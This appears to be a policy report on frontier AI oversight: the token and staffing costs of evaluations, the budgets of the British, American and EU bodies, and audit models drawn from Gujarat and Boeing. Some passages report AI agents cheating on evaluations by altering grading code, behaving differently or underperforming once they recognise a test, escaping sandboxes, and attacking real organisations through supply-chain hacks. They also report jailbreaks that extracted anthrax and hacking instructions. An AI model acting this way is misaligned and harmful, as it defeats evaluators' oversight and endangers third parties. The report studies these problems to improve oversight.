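A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. An expert would need about 20 hours to break into one of AISI's simulated networks, and no model managed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator that keeps the same cap while models improve will miss more and more of what they can do.

### A worked example

If an evaluator gives a model ten attempts at each of 78 hacking tasks and allows 50 million tokens per attempt, the test uses up to 39 billion tokens. At an assumed average price of $2 to $10 per million tokens, using all 39 billion would cost between $78,000 and $390,000.

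Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the model can do a week of expert work. It sets 100 tasks and again gives the model ten attempts at each, with a limit of 2 billion tokens per attempt. The test uses up to 2 trillion tokens and costs between $4 million and $20 million.

The assumed prices look too high. AISI reports that attempts capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If every attempt had used all 50 million tokens, the price would have averaged 20 cents per million tokens and stayed below $1.20.

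| Test | Tokens | Cost at $2 to $10 per million | Cost at 20 cents to $1.20 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 hacking tasks | 39 billion | $78,000 to $390,000 | $7,800 to $46,800 |
| 100 week-long tasks | 2 trillion | $4 million to $20 million | $400,000 to $2.4 million |

The cost could be lower because agents reread their earlier work at every step, and developers usually charge much less for text that their servers have recently processed. It could also be lower because some attempts end early when the agent succeeds, in which case the real price per token was higher than 20 cents. AISI's costs are for models released up to November 2025, and a larger model could cost more.

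Ten attempts per task may still be too few, because a model that succeeds once in twenty tries would fail all ten about 60% of the time. The size of the test is realistic, though. McFadyen and colleagues set caps on their five main benchmarks that allowed up to 55 billion tokens per model, although many attempts ended sooner.

The developer can run the same test for less than an outsider can. Anthropic spends about 15 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue from Claude, so a test that would cost an outsider $20 million at its usual prices would cost Anthropic about $3 million. A law that made developers supply the computing for official tests would therefore save the public more than it cost the firm. But Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, so a large test could also reduce its sales.

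### Ways to spend less on tokens

Evaluators can save money by running a cheap version of a test on every model and spending more only on the models that do well. This works for ranking, but a regulator has to set a low threshold for the second stage because the cheap test can understate what a model can do. In AISI's example, a model that scored 5% on a cheap test would have scored 30% on an expensive one.

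An evaluator can also choose the budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when additional tokens only prolong attempts that will fail anyway. Irregular proposed the measure to help judge whether a criminal could afford an attack. It is less useful for ruling out an ability, since the budget with the lowest cost per success may be too small to produce the rare success that worries a regulator.

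AISI is working on methods to predict the results of high-compute runs from low-compute ones. The steady gain from each doubling makes this plausible, but a forecast can fail if the curve flattens or a model suddenly solves a new kind of task. AISI also wants to define minimum informative budgets by checking when more tokens stop helping a model solve harder tasks.

The EvalEval Coalition thinks that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening evaluations combined. A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, and most publish only a final score. The coalition has created a common format for detailed records so that later evaluators can build on earlier runs.

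If the tasks and solutions from safety tests become public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then repeat an answer without having the ability being tested. Public agencies could avoid this by sharing them only with each other.

### What token prices leave out

METR recommends counting all the costs of a test, including experiments and human time as well as tokens. For some tests, tokens are a small part of the total cost.

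To interpret a score, evaluators often compare it with what people achieve on the same tasks. METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research problems, has a human baseline of 71 attempts by experts. The computing for one pass through the problems costs between $140 and $840. If each attempt took the full eight hours allowed, at an assumed $100 an hour, the human baseline would cost about $57,000. An evaluator can reuse a baseline for later models, but only until the tasks become too easy for them. This has already happened with some models. AISI found that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, models solved so many of its tasks that it could not calculate a time horizon.

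Laboratory trials are much more expensive. To find out whether a model helps untrained people carry out dangerous biological work, researchers can randomly give some participants access to it, limit the others to ordinary sources, and compare how both groups do on harmless versions of the same tasks. If the model doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, the researchers need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paying each participant $40 an hour for 160 hours would cost $2.6 million, before the cost of laboratories and supervisors, and no improvement in software would shorten the trial.

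Testing dangerous models also requires secure facilities. Evaluators may receive a model without its usual safeguards, so they have to prevent its theft and stop it from reaching outside computers during tests. Anthropic's models hacked into three other organisations during tests, so even a rich developer can fail to isolate a model. The cost of isolation is mostly fixed, so a small agency pays nearly as much as a large one.

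Someone also has to design the tasks, repair broken ones and interpret the results. Ten specialists at an assumed $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $3 million a year, far more than the tokens cost for the hacking test in the worked example.

Testing unreleased models multiplies many of these costs, because a developer may change a model several times before selling it. Testing four versions, each with and without safeguards, takes eight times the tokens of a single test. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. An evaluator who could afford to test only the earlier version would have missed this result.

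### Cheating and awareness of being tested

A cheap test is of little use if its score does not measure what the evaluator thinks it does. An agent cheats when it gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer in a file or changing the program that marks its work, and this makes it look more capable than it is. Training rewards models for good scores, so they can learn to cheat even if nobody intended it.

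Badly designed tests produce similar errors. In the original version of one benchmark for airline customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard withdrew some software for a related benchmark because it leaked data.

Errors can also make a model look less capable. On two of the benchmarks, something went wrong with the test environment in about 40% of runs. The leaderboard's researchers learned this by analysing the records of each attempt, not from the scores. Such checks add to the cost of the test. The hacking test in the worked example produces 780 records, some tens of millions of tokens long, and no team could read them all. Another AI model can search for suspicious passages, but people still have to check what it finds and look for what it missed.

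A model may also detect signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company name or an unusually tidy set of files. It may then behave more cautiously than it would with a real customer, or perform below its ability.

A clean test result is weaker evidence when a model can recognise the test. Suppose one model in ten has some harmful tendency, and a test reveals it 90% of the time if the model does not recognise the test. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model has the tendency from 10% to about 1%. If models with the tendency recognise the test half the time and then behave well, the test catches only 45% of them, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 6%.

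If the model recognises the same signs of a test every time, a thousand runs would measure its behaviour under test very precisely but reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere. Evaluators can build more realistic tasks, keep them secret, compare test behaviour with real use and, with deep enough access, examine the model's internal calculations. These methods require skilled people much more than tokens. Evaluators may also have to redo the work for the next model, which could be better at recognising tests.

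### How long evaluation will stay cheaper

Even a demanding evaluation costs far less than developing a frontier model. The highest token bill in the worked example, $20 million, is 4% of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024 and 0.4% of its R&D compute spending. A laboratory trial and ten specialists would add less than $6 million.

That advantage could shrink if the tasks in a test have to grow as fast as models' time horizons. If horizons double every 4.7 months, tokens grow in proportion to task length and token prices stay the same, the cost of the test rises almost sixfold in a year. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, by Josh You's estimate. A $20 million test is now about 0.05% of Anthropic's annual compute spending, and its share would still be less than 1% after five years at these rates.

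If horizons double every 2.9 months instead, after five years the test would cost about 70% as much as Anthropic's compute. Falling prices could reduce that share. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and if token prices fell by 40% every year, the share would be about 5%. None of these trends is likely to continue unchanged for five years, but evaluation will probably remain much cheaper than development for the next few years.

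A public evaluator with a fixed budget would run short of money much sooner. At the slower of the two rates and constant prices, a test that costs $4 million today would cost about $23 million a year from now, more than twice the annual budget of the American government's center for assessing new models. Cheaper tokens would reduce that cost but not the cost of human baselines, which also rises with the length of the tasks. If three experts each attempt 100 week-long tasks at $100 an hour, the baseline costs $1.2 million, and month-long tasks would cost about four times as much. The evaluator's budget doesn't need to match the developer's, but it does need to grow as models take on longer tasks.

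## Staff, pay and independence in the public bodies that oversee AI

Public evaluators compete for staff with the companies whose models they test. A government with a bigger budget can buy more computing power, but it can't hire experienced evaluators as reliably, because pay rules, nationality requirements and slow hiring limit whom it can employ. CAISSI in the United States, AISI in Britain and the European Commission's AI Office all face a shortage of these evaluators, though their budgets and powers differ greatly.

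### Budgets and headcounts

In the table below, CAISI's budget and the yearly British figure come from AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. AISI's total funding and pay come from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI's headcount and the AI Office's budget and pay come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The European staff numbers come from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, gave those numbers to a member of the European Parliament.

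| | CAISSI | AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year | about $80 million a year; £360 million in total | €46.5 million, period not stated |
| Staff | | about 250 in August 2025, of whom 90 were technical | more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit |
| Pay | | up to £145,000 ($195,000), except for senior leaders | $55,000 to $120,000 in job advertisements, with little tax |
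| Access to models | voluntary | voluntary | legal right, backed by fines |

The British figures are hard to reconcile. An annual budget eight times CAISI's would be about £60 million, so £360 million would last six years. The New York Times counted only about 100 employees in May 2026, which would mean that AISI had lost more than half its staff in nine months. That probably did not happen, since AISI was publishing several reports a month, so the newspaper may have counted only the technical staff.

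Counts of the AI Office's safety unit range from about 35 to just over 40. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported 36 people a few days before the office's enforcement powers began. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was expanding by 38 people. Those 38 were probably the existing unit, because 38 new recruits would have doubled its size, and Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) cited a count of only about 40 in late September.

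If the unit focused on ten developers, it would have fewer than four people for each. The SEC had three monitors for each investment bank before 2008, and they did not have to test anything as unfamiliar as a new AI model.

### Competing with the companies for specialists

Transformer reported that technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, and that a few have received packages worth hundreds of millions. A $1 million package is about eight times the top salary the AI Office advertised and five times AISI's usual maximum. The highest ordinary salary in the American civil service is a little below $200,000.

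An overseer's costs can therefore rise with the industry's spending even if no company resists oversight, because higher offers from developers make engineers more expensive for regulators too. Paying 36 specialists $1 million each would cost the AI Office $36 million a year. The European Union could afford that, but its fixed pay scales leave little room for such offers. At the same salary, CAISSI could hire ten people, with no money left for computers. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, recommends that European governments hire AI experts at close to industry pay.

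AISI's experience suggests that matching industry pay may not be necessary. Many of its staff turned down pay packages worth millions to do what some of them call a "tour of duty" in government. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wants CAISSI to recruit people on the same basis. But nobody knows how many specialists would accept such a pay cut, and those who accept one may return to industry after a few years.

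Selling shares to avoid a conflict of interest can cost a recruit more than taking a lower salary. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped found AISI and now chairs it, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 its value was approaching $900 billion. Shares worth £10,000 at the earlier valuation could have grown to about £2 million, before allowing for new shares the company issued. An engineer with a large shareholding in an AI developer might refuse a government job for this reason alone.

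#### Nationality, clearance and slow hiring

The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, and it faces informal pressure to balance its staff across the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, told Transformer that the pool of European AI specialists is very small and that many of them move to the United States or prefer cities other than Brussels. Hiring takes several months, so some candidates accept other jobs first. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

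AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and its founders set it up to avoid much of the civil service's usual bureaucracy. These differences may explain its faster growth better than pay does. This is because European officials' low taxes narrow the gap between the two bodies' salaries, and both bodies pay far less than industry.

The AI Office has had trouble filling the posts it planned. In autumn 2025, it had about 125 staff and wanted 35 more by the end of the year. In November, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported plans for another 53, partly for duties that lawmakers had not yet approved. By August 2026, the office had about 145 people, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. That was still fewer than the roughly 160 it had wanted by the end of 2025.

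Slow hiring also means that each departure leaves a post empty for longer. If a unit of 36 lost a fifth of its staff each year and took six months to replace each person, between three and four posts, or a tenth of the unit, would be empty on average, even with funding for all 36.

The need for security clearances further limits whom these bodies can hire. American clearances generally require citizenship, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. Applicants may also wait months for a clearance. CAISSI needs cleared staff because the voluntary American testing framework uses a classified threshold to decide which models it covers. AISI recruited some of its staff from the British intelligence agencies, where people already have clearances.

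Senior posts have also been hard to fill. The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico. In January 2026, the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. Simon Möller, who leads the unit's work on AI safety, came from Google. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined in early 2025 and has since left.

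### Proposals to enlarge them

CAISSI's budget has stayed at $10 million for three years. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the centre permanently in law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. He called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that he did so because he thought nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

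If each specialist costs $300,000, including overheads, $10 million pays for 33 people, $20 million for 66 and $100 million for 333, with nothing left for computing or secure facilities. The difference between 66 and 333 people shows how little people agree about what the job requires.

Both parties and the White House support giving the centre more money. Kratsios told a congressional hearing that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Even if Congress authorises a larger budget, it must appropriate the money separately. On November 20, three weeks before a deadline to avoid a government shutdown, Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described talks on 2027 federal spending as deadlocked.

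In Europe, the most widely repeated staffing target is 160 people by 2030. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) attributes it to Pour Demain, a policy organisation that considered the EU AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a Czech news item, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter. Neither article explains how Pour Demain arrived at 160.

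Other estimates are similar. Dagens PS put the likely need at more than 150. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for more than 200 people to implement the rules, pointing out that Britain already had over 150 people working on advanced AI, although it had no law to enforce. These estimates may come from a shared impression that the unit is several times too small rather than from separate calculations of its workload.

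A unit of 160 people would have 16 for each of the ten developers. Even at the top of the advertised pay range, the 124 extra salaries would cost only about $15 million a year, but recruiting the staff would be harder. The whole AI Office has grown by about 20 people since autumn 2025. At that pace, the safety unit would need more than five years to reach 160, even if every new recruit joined it. At the faster pace since December 2024, when the office had about 85 staff, it would need nearly three and a half years and would just meet the target.

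### CAISSI after it stopped publishing

CAISI completed dozens of evaluations on its small budget. In July 2026, it published a joint assessment with AISI that found Kimi K3, a Chinese model, less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, so the evaluators did not need its developer's permission to test it.

By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISSI had suddenly stopped releasing its safety reports. Staff had left, and the centre had gone through two directors since April. The first lost the job within days, and the second resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now also serves as acting director.

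The White House has taken a larger role in running the centre. Two former officials told AP that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. Six months earlier, according to that report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

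Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen if a better-funded CAISSI did better tests but sent the results only to officials who want American companies to release their models quickly. Secret reports can still help the government fix a dangerous fault, but outsiders cannot judge whether the tests were good or whether anyone acted on the results.

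### What AISI found

AISI has published far more, and some of its findings are unwelcome to the companies whose cooperation it needs. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In one exercise that The New York Times observed, four specialists used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. In about six hours, the institute's specialists also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtained hacking tips.

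In summaries of its 2026 work, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability. It also found that two recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Such measurements help a government judge how long a safeguard on closed models will keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation.

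Good relations with developers have helped AISI work quickly. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its results six days after the company announced the model. But AISI does not receive information about how developers train their leading models, and it cannot order a company to fix anything. It also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

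Some of AISI's spending also helps other overseers. The institute gives away its testing software, including a tool that stops a test once further runs would add little precision. The AI Office and CAISSI can use such tools without paying to develop them. AISI also leads a fund that has raised £27 million for 60 outside projects on making AI systems behave as intended.

### The agents that attacked real targets

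AISI worked on containing dangerous models well before one of its own tests went wrong. In March 2026, it released a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment where evaluators run them. In April, it reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the operators was and reconstructed part of its research history, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

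Later in the summer, AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they trust. On October 1, AISI described the security changes it had made and acknowledged that more work remained. It published its analysis of the model's behaviour three weeks later.

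Both the repairs and the investigation take specialists away from testing, so an accident disrupts a small evaluator more than a large one. If ten specialists spent three months on such an incident, AISI would lose about 3% of its technical staff's working time for the year, while the AI Office's unit of 36 would lose 7%.

Anthropic had similar accidents, so a developer's budget would not have guaranteed safe testing. AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation and found that it carried out unauthorised supply-chain activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulation protects outsiders, but agents may recognise that they are being tested.

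### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

Before it gained enforcement powers, the AI Office spent much of its time on the Code of Practice, which 27 companies had signed by September 2025. A small team can send demanding questions quickly, as the office did in August 2026, but checking the answers will take much longer.

The office's workload is also growing. A change to EU law has made it responsible for supervising some AI products, including those that a developer builds on its own model, as well as the models themselves. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned the Commission not to use all its enforcement resources on hacking and loss of control. The office has around 36 specialists, so it can't focus on one danger without neglecting another.

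More staff cannot fix gaps in a regulator's legal powers. When OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the AI Act applied, because the law generally exempts testing before release. Political caution also limits enforcement. By late September, the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to tighten regulation, given the economic and geopolitical harm that acting alone could cause. Voss, who belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

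### Money, powers and political control

AISI and CAISSI both rely on voluntary access, but AISI has produced more. Its larger budget may be one reason, though it also has more freedom in hiring and a government that lets it publish. The AI Office has stronger powers than either, yet it has released little about what particular models can do. This could be because its team is small, because its powers are new, or because its job is to enforce a law, which often requires confidentiality. The three bodies differ in at least three ways, so comparing them cannot show how much any one difference matters.

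CAISI's own history is slightly more informative. Its publications stopped while its budget stayed the same, so something other than its budget must have changed. The lack of a permanent director does not sufficiently explain the stop, since AISI had only an interim director in May 2026 and kept publishing. White House involvement is a plausible cause, but staff departures could have had a similar effect, and the administration has not explained its reasons.

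By cooperating, the three bodies could make up for some of one another's weaknesses. The AI Office has a right to obtain models and can appoint outside experts to test them, while AISI has a large technical staff but no right to demand access. They would still be drawing on a small number of people. Christoph considers the pool of independent evaluators who can assess frontier models even thinner than the AI Office's own safety unit, and many evaluators outside government depend on the developers for access or income.

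## Auditors paid for by industry

A third-party audit adds people to oversight without increasing the public budget. The developer hires an audit firm to check its claims and practices, the auditors do the detailed work, and the agency reads their report. If ten developers each paid for a team of ten specialists at $300,000 per person, they would spend $30 million a year, three times CAISI's budget. Audit firms can also ignore civil service pay scales, although they recruit from the same small pool of people.

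Auditors have a reason to hide problems because the audited firm usually chooses and pays them. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep that client for five years. If a bad report would make the client leave, the auditor gains $5 million by staying quiet. By Becker's reasoning, if someone re-checks one audit in five and always catches a false report, the penalty must be at least $25 million to outweigh that gain. An auditor whose income did not depend on the client's goodwill would have much less to gain from a false report, so a smaller penalty would be enough to deter it.

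### Changing who pays in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Auditors measure pollution on three visits and report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that typically cost some 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

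Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system, which had four parts, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
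- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

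The colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

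Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The improvement was incomplete, since 39% of the particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% when the colleges measured.

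Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings reduces the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

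The dirtiest plants changed most because the board was most likely to act against them. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit. Honest auditors gave the board better information, but plants cleaned up only where they expected the board to act.

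The experiment tested all four parts together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign the bonus at random. Around three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year, with or without the reform. Money raised for the study funded the central pool, so the experiment did not test whether the plants would have accepted a levy.

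The reform was cheap. Audits for all 233 plants would cost about $210,000 a year at the flat rate. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a total extra cost of $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and a benefit of $7,300 per plant.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets Boeing select some of its own employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf, while Boeing continues to pay them. The FAA has delegated work in this way for decades, and flying became much safer over that time. In 2019, its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

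Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the program would also work at low speed.

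The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated most of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

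About 45 FAA employees supervised a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500 people. They did not have to repeat all its work, but they needed to know which systems could cause a crash, when Boeing changed one of them, and what the company's safety analysis assumed. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS failure within seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. An FAA engineer who knew that Boeing had made MCAS stronger, that the system relied on a single sensor, and that the test pilot had reacted slowly would have had good reason to demand a new analysis.

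The FAA also needed to know whether Boeing's delegates felt free to object. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. In 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by requiring the FAA to approve delegates individually and prohibiting interference with their work. Boeing still employs the delegates, so their careers depend on the company even when they delay a profitable aircraft.

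At $300,000 per person, doubling the FAA's supervisory office would cost about $13.5 million a year, less than 1% of Elwell's figure. With the added engineers, the office might have been able to question the MCAS analysis, but only if the flight test staff had shared what they knew.

### What an AI audit should cover

In AI, the most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information.

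Besides testing a model, auditors with that access would see how the company trains its models and divides its computing power, read the records of its safety decisions, and interview staff. Records of computing use could, for example, reveal a powerful model that the company was using internally but had not mentioned. The proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

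| Assurance level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers particular systems | Best current practice, recommended for all frontier developers |
| 2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a review of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider review than at level 2 | Not yet feasible |
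| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor working at the first two levels therefore cannot rule out the kind of deception that Boeing admitted. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Under that rule, a change as large as the one to MCAS would have required a new review.

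To keep auditors independent, they propose that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard contracts stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between audit firms and developers. They want urgent work on making auditors less dependent on developers' money, but do not make this a condition for starting audits. Several contributors work for organisations that already test AI systems, so they have some interest in a growing market for audits.

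They also recommend a nonprofit body to supervise the auditors, with the government approving its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to inspect the auditors of listed companies. In 2024, that board found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits it inspected. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates how common the problem is, but even auditors who expect inspections often do too little work.

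### State laws and voluntary promises

Illinois and California have passed laws on AI auditors, and the leading developers have made their own promises. In the table below, the Illinois row comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The California row combines SB 813, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), with AB 1405, as summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

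| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor may see | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer, but not according to the result | All material reasonably necessary, without redactions | No dedicated body |
| California laws | Developer, from auditors the state has registered | Developer, but not according to the result if the state has designated the auditor | Whatever the developer agrees to show | A state agency, which can remove auditors |
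| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Developer, under standard terms | Developer, until someone finds a better method | Models, training, computing use, records and staff | A new nonprofit body |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Unclear | Much of what an employee sees | No outside body so far |
| White House accord | Apparently the developer | Apparently the developer | Unclear | An overseer whom the president appoints |

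Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement takes effect in January 2028 and covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Auditors must report whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer with an unambitious plan could therefore get a good report by following it.

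In Illinois, auditors can see more than the state can. A developer may make auditors read documents on its premises and stop them from taking notes, but it must show them the unredacted versions. It may remove trade secrets and security information from the audit report before sending it to the state. If the Attorney General asks for the report, the law also provides for a redacted copy. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can, but an official cannot easily tell whether a redaction hides a secret or an embarrassing finding.

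On paper, Gujarat's old system was in some ways stricter on auditors than Illinois is, since it required certificates and limited how long an auditor could work for the same plant. Illinois bans paying auditors according to results and bans financial interests between auditor and developer, but neither ban stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year. Penalties under the law reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even if the state could impose them on auditors, they would be far below the $25 million in the example above.

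Reputation may do more to keep AI audits reliable than it did for audits in Gujarat, because there are only a few large developers and an auditor who approved one just before a disaster would become widely known for it. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in a market with few auditors, but they point out that it did not keep American financial reporting reliable. For example, Lehman's auditor was one of the four largest accounting firms in the world.

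California's SB 813 focuses on the auditors' qualifications. A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise in assessing AI risks, and it must set up procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest, misleading statements or poor work. Developers do not have to hire one, and the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

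From January 2029, AB 1405 bans unregistered people from selling or conducting audits of compliance with state law. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law stops them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor can still hope for an offer later.

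Complaints are a poor way to discover lenient audits, because the developer and the auditor both benefit from the leniency. The agency will depend on employees who speak out unless it re-checks some audits itself, as the colleges did in Gujarat. Supervising auditors costs money even without such checks. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the scheme, which is between half and all of CAISSI's budget. Registration fees will pay at least part of the cost.

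Altman has said that OpenAI will match Amodei's promise to embed outside evaluators. Evaluators who work at a developer every day could hear about a design change as it happens, unlike the FAA's certification engineers, but they may also become reluctant to criticise colleagues they like. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Federal Reserve's supervisors were in close contact with Silicon Valley Bank, but this did not make them forceful.

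Refusing payment removes only some of the pressure on an auditor. METR, for example, does not charge developers for its evaluations, but a developer that dislikes its findings can still legally end the arrangement.

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It has no legal force. President Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, but the accord would give that person no power to make a company hand over its auditor's report or keep an auditor who had reported problems.

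### Levies on industry

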